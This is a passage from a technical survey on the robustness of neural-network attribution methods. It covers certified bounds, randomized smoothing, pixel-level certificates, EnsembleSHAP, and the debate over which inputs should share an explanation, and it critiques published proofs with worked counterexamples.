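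No map exceeded its L_∞ bound. On average, the Euclidean bounds were 1.4 to 4.8 times the distances the attack achieved. Wang and Kong also report the smallest gap between bound and attack for any image, which was only 0.0001 in some settings. But that is the best case in the dataset, so it gives little idea of how tight the bound is for a typical image.

They cite the fact that networks with a higher τ tend to have a smaller bound on the angle as support for their earlier link between angle and ranking. The angles under attack don't support that link. On MNIST, the network with the highest τ also had the largest average angle, and on CIFAR-10 the network with the smallest angle had only the fourth-highest τ.

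The L_2 tests were less demanding. Their budget was 0.05 on the two smaller datasets and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Either budget, spread evenly over an image, changes each value by less than half a step on the usual 0–255 scale. The tests also used ordinary PGD, which searches for images that change the predicted label rather than the attribution map. Even so, up to 6.2% of the attacked maps fell outside the bound.

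If the attribution had been linear in those balls, no map could have done so. Wang and Kong treat these cases as rare violations of a weak assumption and multiply the bound by a correction factor

$$c=\max\left\{1,\;\frac{\|g(x+\varepsilon v_{\max})-g(x)\|_2}{\xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon}\right\}$$

where v_max is the direction that H stretches most. All the attacked maps fell within the corrected bound. However, the factor depends on a single altered image, and the map can change much more elsewhere in the ball.

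This can fail badly, as with the earlier function f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200x₂). At x₂ = 0.0001 the largest singular value is 8, so a budget of π/100 gives a bound of 0.25 on the change in the gradient. A step of length π/100 covers one full wave and returns the gradient to its starting value, so c = 1 and the bound stays at 0.25. But halfway along the step, the gradient has changed by 4.

Like the earlier bound for ranking thickness, the 2023 bounds use only derivatives at x, so they are proofs about a linear approximation of the map. The attacks are evidence that this approximation often works.

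### Averaging the map over noise

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, call local linearity a strict assumption and try to do without it. They certify an average of many maps instead of a single one. The method runs as follows:

1. Draw a random change η from an L_2 ball of radius r and compute the attribution g(x + η). Repeat this many times and average the results to get the smoothed map h(x).
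2. For an altered image x̃, do the same in a ball of the same size around x̃. If x̃ is close to x, the two balls overlap, and the overlap contributes equally to both averages.
3. The smoothed maps can therefore differ only because of the parts that don't overlap. If no map is ever longer than M, then

$$\|h(\tilde x)-h(x)\|_2\le\Delta = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two balls.

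4. Convert this distance into a lower bound on the cosine between h(x) and h(x̃).

The distance bound needs no assumption about curvature, so it also applies to ReLU networks. The mistake comes in the last step. Wang and Kong give the bound as

$$\cos\big(h(x),h(\tilde x)\big)\ge\frac{\|h(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|_2^2+\Delta^2}}$$

which is the cosine after a change at right angles to h(x), not after the worst possible change. The arcsine relation gives the correct bound, √(1 − Δ²/‖h(x)‖₂²), which holds only when Δ is smaller than the length of h(x). Wang and Kong's own equation for the minimum leads to this result, but they solve it incorrectly.

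The one-feature model f(x) = |x| is a counterexample to the published bound. Its gradient is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. With r = 1, the smoothed gradient is 0.1 at x = 0.1 and −0.1 at x = −0.1. The formula guarantees a cosine of at least 0.45 between these gradients, but they point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1.

The published formula always gives a positive cosine, even when Δ is too large to support any guarantee. This happens once Δ exceeds the length of h(x), which puts the formula's value below 0.71. The average bounds that Wang and Kong report are all below 0.71, ranging from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. The corrected formula therefore gives no guarantee at these averages.

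High-dimensional geometry explains why Δ is so large. On MNIST, with a noise radius of 3.5 and an input budget of 0.5, the two balls share less than 5% of their volume. For a 224 × 224 colour image they share practically none, so Δ is about 2M. Since an average of maps can't be longer than M, the argument then allows the smoothed map to reverse completely. (The low overlap also means that even the published formula can't exceed 0.46 in this MNIST setting, yet one of the reported averages is 0.64. The M used there was probably not a true upper limit.)

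The method could still certify smaller input changes. But even in the best case, where h(x) has length M, Δ is smaller than M only if the two balls share more than half their volume. With r = 3.5, this requires an input budget below about 0.17 on MNIST and 0.012 for the colour image.

In practice the smoothed maps were far more stable than this analysis can prove. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 MNIST images for each combination of radius and budget and found no cosine below their published bound. On CIFAR-10, smoothing IG for an ordinarily trained network raised its top-k intersection under attack from 47% to 53% and τ from 0.17 to 0.38. But smoothing slightly lowered both measures for networks trained with IG-NORM or TRADES.

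### Certifying individual pixels

A bound on one number for the whole image, such as the cosine, doesn't show which parts of the map are reliable. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) also average over noise, but give a separate result for each pixel. They convert the scores to a binary map, marking the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant, and compute this map for 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise added.

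The method certifies a pixel as important if it is important in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, and as unimportant if it is unimportant in more than 75%. Otherwise, the method abstains. It estimates these shares from 100 copies, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

The radius follows from a property of Gaussian noise. Suppose that a pixel is important with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ. After an input change δ, this probability is still at least

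$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.15 and p = 0.75, the certified radius is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10.

So a certified pixel remains important in most noisy copies of any image within that radius, though the share may fall from 75% to just over 50%. The guarantee doesn't cover the map that the attribution method produces without noise. It also doesn't cover score changes within the top K%, so the highest-scoring pixel can drop to the bottom of that group and remain certified.

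Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers (four convolutional networks and a vision transformer), using 100 images and radii of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22. When they computed attribution maps at the input layer, the share of certified pixels was close to zero for most gradient-based methods, including IG. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the highest share, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Larger radii reduced the share for most methods because they require more noise.

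A high certified share isn't always a sign of a good attribution method. At the final layer of the convolutional networks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation were among the most certifiable methods, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every noisy copy. When Anani and colleagues placed four images in a grid, the maps from these two methods located the right image no better than chance. RISE and relevance propagation gave the best balance between stability and finding the right image.

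The share also depends on K. If the ranking were random in every noisy copy, each pixel would still be outside the top 10% nine times out of ten, which is enough to certify it as unimportant. At small K, the number of pixels certified as important is therefore more informative than the total number certified.

These radii are tiny compared with the perturbations in the attacks described earlier. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L_2 distance of 0.10 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. The L_∞ budget of 8 steps that Ghorbani and colleagues used allows an L_2 distance of about 12, more than 100 times the certified radius. An attacker with that budget could easily leave the ball, even if the method certified every pixel.

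A stricter threshold would extend the radius, but 100 copies are too few to certify pixels at a much higher one. No method certified any pixels at a threshold of 95%, because even if all 100 copies agreed, we could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is above about 93%.

### Counting altered features instead of measuring distance

For text, an L_2 radius makes little sense, because an attacker replaces whole words. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) instead limits how many words the attacker may change, but not how much each one changes. The threat also differs from the attribution attack, because the attacker wants to flip the label while keeping the altered words out of the explanation, so that nobody notices them.

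The method works only for classifiers that repeatedly hide most of the words at random, classify the remaining subset, and then take a majority vote. A word's score for a label is the share of all subsets that contain the word and receive that label, divided by the number of words in a subset. These scores add up to the label's share of the vote, a property close to completeness.

If a 100-word review is classified by a vote over subsets of 20 words, with 80% of the subsets voting "positive" and 20% "negative", an attacker must switch at least 30% of the subsets to "negative" to flip the result. Every subset that switches contains at least one altered word, so if the attacker changes two words, the switches add at least 0.3/20 = 0.015 to those words' combined score. An unaltered word can gain only from subsets that it shares with an altered word, which limits its gain to 0.0035. The altered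 words therefore tend to rise in the ranking. Wang and Jia use this reasoning to calculate how many altered words must appear among the top e words.

The printed proof has gaps, however. It leaves out subsets that switch from "negative" to "positive", which can cancel some of the gain. With three or more labels, the attacker may not need new votes for the new winning label. If the votes are split 60–40 between A and B, moving half of A's votes to a third label C makes B the winner without raising any word's score for B. This can arise in AG News, one of the three datasets in the tests, which has four labels.

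Wang and Jia plot the share of altered words that the theorem guarantees the method will find. This share rises as the list of top words gets longer and falls as the attacker changes more words. In tests with real attacks on IMDb film reviews, the method's top five words included 89% of the words that acted as a backdoor trigger, compared with 49% for Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. But the theorem applies only when the label flips, so it doesn't limit how much the explanation can change while the label stays the same.

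### Certified training against irrelevant features

A norm bound is well suited to making certain scores small, because then their direction doesn't matter. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use one to stop networks from relying on features that people have marked as irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on a chest X-ray. Their objective is

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

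where m is a mask with 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The penalty is the largest gradient on the masked features anywhere in the ball, and the ball allows only those features to change.

Finding this maximum exactly is intractable, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. Rand-R⁴ samples random points in the ball and Adv-R⁴ searches it with gradients, so both can underestimate the maximum. Cert-R⁴ uses a convex relaxation, which replaces the network's possible behaviour in the ball with a larger set that is easier to analyse. This gives an upper bound on the maximum, which training then lowers.

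If the bound for an image is B, changing its masked features by a distance of ε can change the output by at most Bε. This follows by adding up the gradient along a straight line between the two inputs. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser limit, Bε(1 + ε/2), from the claim that a bound on the gradient also bounds the Hessian. The sine example shows that this claim is false in general, but the Bε limit doesn't depend on it.

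They report that their approach misclassifies 20% less often than earlier methods, and that it works with masks for only a fifth of the training images. These results are for the whole approach, not for certified training alone. The penalty doesn't force B to be small, so each image needs its own check after training. The objective doesn't constrain the gradient on the relevant features, so their scores can still change order within the ball.

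## Which inputs should have the same attribution

Certificates and attacks on explanations both start from a ball around the input and treat a large change in the attribution inside it as a failure. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, defend the underlying idea that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They argue that an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant nearby, because otherwise nobody could use it to predict what the model does with neighbouring inputs.

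Applied to an input ball, the argument has three premises:

1. Inputs within a small L_p distance of each other are similar.
2. If a model gives similar inputs the same label, it treats them in the same way.
3. An attribution should describe how the model treats an input.

Under an L_p-norm bound, inputs in the ball with the same label should have nearly the same attribution. But the ball may include inputs that the model treats differently, and it may leave out distant inputs that look or mean the same to a person.

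### Close inputs that the model treats differently

An unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that even a two-class model that reasoned at random would give two inputs the same label half the time. To test the second premise without relying on an attribution method, they built a model in which an extractor picks about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review and a classifier receives only those words, so the words it uses are known.

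They then replaced words while preserving the sentence's meaning and the model's label, and searched for the version whose selected words overlapped least with the original selection. Synonyms counted as the same word. Even so, 31.8% of the sentences had a version with no overlap when 10% of the words were changed, and 50.5% did when 20% were changed, so a faithful attribution for these sentences would have to change completely.

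The experiment shows that a changed attribution can be correct, although the model is unusual and the search looked for the worst case. An ordinary classifier sees every word, so its reasoning may shift more gradually than a choice of a few words does.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. In their example, a small network gives neighbouring points the same label, but its internal representations of some resemble those of the other class. They therefore divide the percentage change in the attribution by the change in the input, the internal representation or the logits. A large change in the attribution then counts for less if the model's behaviour has also changed a lot.

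Dividing by the change in the logits can still penalize an attribution for the model's own behavior. In the earlier sine example, f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200x₂), the gradient turns by 127 degrees between two points with the same output, although it correctly describes the model at both. The ratio would be infinite there without the small minimum that Agarwal and colleagues set for the denominator.

### Adding the model's output to the definition

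Kiourti, Singh and colleagues make the output part of the definition of similar inputs in *Rethinking Robustness*, released in December 2025. An input x̃ is similar to x if

$$|f_y(\tilde x)-f_y(x)|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x-x\|_2\le r$$

where y is the predicted class. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average attribution distance over such inputs:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|_2\big]$$

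Lower values mean a more robust attribution. The average describes typical similar inputs, not the worst one that an attacker could find.

Estimating this average requires similar images, and random noise was a poor way to produce them. Noise of up to 0.05 per value made the network misclassify about half of the noisy images, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. Kiourti and colleagues instead train a separate generative adversarial network (GAN) for each image. A GAN's generator turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Here the "real" images are about 1,500 copies of x, so the generator learns to produce near-copies. Extra terms in the generator's loss are meant to preserve the class and control the logit.

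The generated images may not meet the definition. The training doesn't enforce the distance limit r, and Kiourti and colleagues acknowledge that similar-looking images may not be close in L_2 distance. They also choose a large δ (5 in their examples) and rely on the unchanged class to limit how far the logit can move. The logit condition then adds little to the older requirement that the label stay the same.

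The printed penalty on the logit also conflicts with the definition. With δ = 5, an image with exactly the original logit receives a penalty of 5, while an image whose logit is 6 lower receives none. This may be a misprint, since the generated images reportedly stay within δ.

To test whether OSR measures the attribution method or the model, a good and a bad network were trained on each of three datasets. The bad networks were trained for only one or two passes through the data. The good and bad networks' accuracies were 99.1% and about 69% on MNIST, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on chest X-rays.

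OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for the good and bad networks. An older sensitivity measure, which compares an image's attribution with those of nearby images in the dataset, ranked them differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, it ranked IG last for the good network but fourth for the bad one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last.

Kiourti and colleagues take the constant order as evidence that OSR is independent of how well the model is trained. But OSR uses an absolute L_2 distance, which favours methods with small scores on any network. Repeating the comparison with maps scaled to unit length would show how much of the agreement comes from scale.

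Even a strict limit on changes to the logit would allow inputs with very different gradients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola slightly altered a photograph of a bull mastiff. The class probability moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map changed dramatically. Dombrowski and colleagues also kept the outputs nearly constant in a targeted attack that reproduced a chosen map.

A still stricter definition could require two inputs to activate exactly the same units of a ReLU network. Their gradients would be identical, so the gradient attribution would pass the test on every ReLU network, even an erratic one. A stability test therefore reveals less about the model's local behaviour when the definition already captures more of it.

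### Similar inputs outside the ball

Distance also doesn't match how noticeable a change is to people. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020) shows two altered versions of a photograph with the same L_2 distortion, one with faint noise everywhere and the other with a visible patch.

For example, turning a 7 × 7 black patch white in a 224 × 224 colour image changes 147 values by 255 each. The L_2 distance is about 3,100, almost the same as for the earlier change of 8 steps in every value. An L_2 ball around the original image that is large enough to contain the noisy image therefore also contains the patched one.

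Other changes that people hardly notice lie far outside any small L_p ball. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel changes every value by 255, the largest possible L_∞ distance.

Jere and colleagues suggest measuring changes by image rank instead. They decompose each colour channel into simple patterns and keep only the k strongest, which usually blurs the image. But a 224 × 224 image has at most 224 such versions, so this method covers only a narrow range of changes.

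A small continuous change to categorical data may not produce a real input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested explanations on the COMPAS criminal-justice data by comparing each person only with similar people among about 600 test cases.

Text has no natural L_p radius either, since two words can share most of their letters and mean different things. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide the change in the attribution by how perceptible the change in the text is:

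$$k(s)=\max_{\tilde s}\frac{d\big(g(s),g(\tilde s)\big)}{d_s(s,\tilde s)}$$

Here s is the original text and s̃ is an altered version with the same predicted class. The numerator is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is Pearson's correlation between the two attributions. A high k means a barely perceptible edit greatly changes the attribution.

They use two kinds of measure for the denominator. One compares the texts' sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate network computes to represent each text's meaning. The other is the relative rise in perplexity, which measures how poorly the language model GPT-2 predicts the text. They also count new grammatical errors but report them separately.

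Their example "press the delete key" shows why the denominator matters. Replacing "press" with "hit" barely changes the meaning (similarity 0.98), but the attributions become uncorrelated (ρ = −0.05). An older attack replaced "press" with "newspaper", which lowered the similarity to 0.8 and left a correlation of 0.6. Both edits change one word, so a limit on the number of altered words does not distinguish them, but k is 30 for "hit" and only 1.1 for "newspaper".

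Their own attack ranks the words by how much removing each one changes the attribution. For the highest-ranked words, a language model proposes 15 replacements that fit the context, and the attack keeps those that change the attribution most without changing the label. Over a range of edit sizes, its estimates of k were mostly 30% to 50% higher than the older attack's with sentence embeddings, and 50% to 150% higher with perplexity. The search maximises only the numerator of k, so it could still miss an edit with a higher ratio.

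These measures of perceptibility also have faults. In one sports headline, an edit changes "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", which sets the quarterback Ben Roethlisberger against his own team, yet the whole text still gets a similarity of 0.97. Perplexity measures fluency rather than meaning, and if an edit makes the text more fluent, the denominator becomes negative. These measures can include more of the relevant edits than an L_p ball, but they rely on another model to determine what counts as similar.

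An L_p ball around an input contains only inputs, so it does not cover changes to the model itself. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives a separate theorem for those changes.

### Whether the method or the model is unstable

Some instability comes from the attribution method. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input, can give different scores when rerun on the same input and model. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando ran several methods 50 times on each of 50 inputs per dataset. With random forests on two of the four datasets, SHAP reliably ranked more of the top features than LIME did for every input. SHAP's advantage was smaller on heart-disease data.

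Plain gradients have no such randomness, so they would score perfectly on this test, however fragile they are.

How similar the explanations for nearby inputs are also depends on the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a small neural network. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove a guarantee that methods such as SHAP and RISE give similar explanations for nearby inputs. The guarantee is stronger the more likely the model's output is to change smoothly between those inputs.

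Methods that score features from the model's outputs on altered inputs benefit directly from steady outputs. Gradient attributions also need steady derivatives. In the sine example, suppose a method scores each feature by how much the output falls when that feature is set to zero. Because the function is additive, these scores equal the IG scores from a zero baseline, which hardly change while the gradient changes direction. Both attributions are correct, but the scores describe the effect of removing a feature, while the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input.

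*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) claims that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model has robust explanations "for free". For gradients, this can hold only if robustness requires the model's derivatives, as well as its outputs, to change little when the input changes slightly.

### Stability and faithfulness

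If the model isn't robust, averaging explanations over nearby inputs can still make them steadier. Tan and Tian prove that this averaging, which SmoothGrad uses, can make the explanation less faithful to the model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) call this loss of faithfulness an "explanation gap", because the smoothed explanation belongs to a surrogate model. SmoothGrad also had the lowest fidelity in experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, although it was the second most robust method by OSR. Their fidelity score measures how well the summed attributions of a set of features predict the fall in output when those features take baseline values.

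But fidelity scores depend heavily on how the evaluator removes features. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods for text and could make any of them score best by choosing whether to delete words, replace them or pad the sentence. SmoothGrad's last place may therefore be due as much to the test as to the method.

Smoothing can also improve fidelity. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures the squared error between the output change an attribution predicts and the actual change. Under certain assumptions, smoothing reduces both this error and the attribution's sensitivity. An attribution that is far more sensitive than the model's output must have large prediction errors at some nearby input.

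The sine example shows how both results can be true. At x₂ = 0, the second feature's gradient is 2. If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the positive and negative slopes nearly cancel, and the score falls to about 0.0007.

| Increase in x₂ | Actual change in output | Gradient's prediction | SmoothGrad's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.2000 | 0.0001 |

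The gradient predicts the change almost exactly for the small step, but for the large one it predicts over 20 times the actual change, and SmoothGrad comes much closer. Sarpong and Commey therefore conclude that the conflict is between fidelity at a point and average fidelity over a neighbourhood, not between stability and fidelity in general.

The purpose of an explanation determines which kind of fidelity matters. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies partly on background noise, using different noise in each image. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes this noise, but someone studying the objects in the images needs the features that the model uses consistently. In the second case, the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

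*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. Stability can help rule out attributions that are accidents of a particular input, but it isn't sufficient for faithfulness, because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

### The case for keeping the ball

The L_p ball is still useful because anyone can check whether an image lies within ε of the original, and two research groups can test the same set of inputs. A set defined by a text-similarity measure changes whenever someone replaces the sentence encoder.

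PGD can also search the ball efficiently, and certified bounds can be proved for it. For instance, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast a SmoothGrad map can change as the input changes. The limit is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise.

Such proofs also apply to stricter definitions of similarity. Every input that meets Kiourti and colleagues' definition lies in an L_2 ball of radius r. If a proof shows that the attribution distance is at most T throughout that ball, OSR can't exceed T either.

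Defenders of the L_p ball can treat it as a minimum requirement on the model and the attribution method together, that inputs inside the ball get similar attributions, without claiming that the ball contains every similar input. If two indistinguishable scans of a slide produce different attribution maps, a pathologist can't rely on either map to learn what the network generally looks for, even if each is faithful to how the network processed its scan. The remedy is a smoother model if the network processes the two scans differently, or another attribution method if it doesn't.

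To judge an attribution method separately from the model, Ju and colleagues recommend testing it on adversarially trained models and leaving out low-confidence predictions. This makes the model's reasoning less likely to change inside the L_p ball, though adversarial training doesn't directly constrain the gradient's direction.
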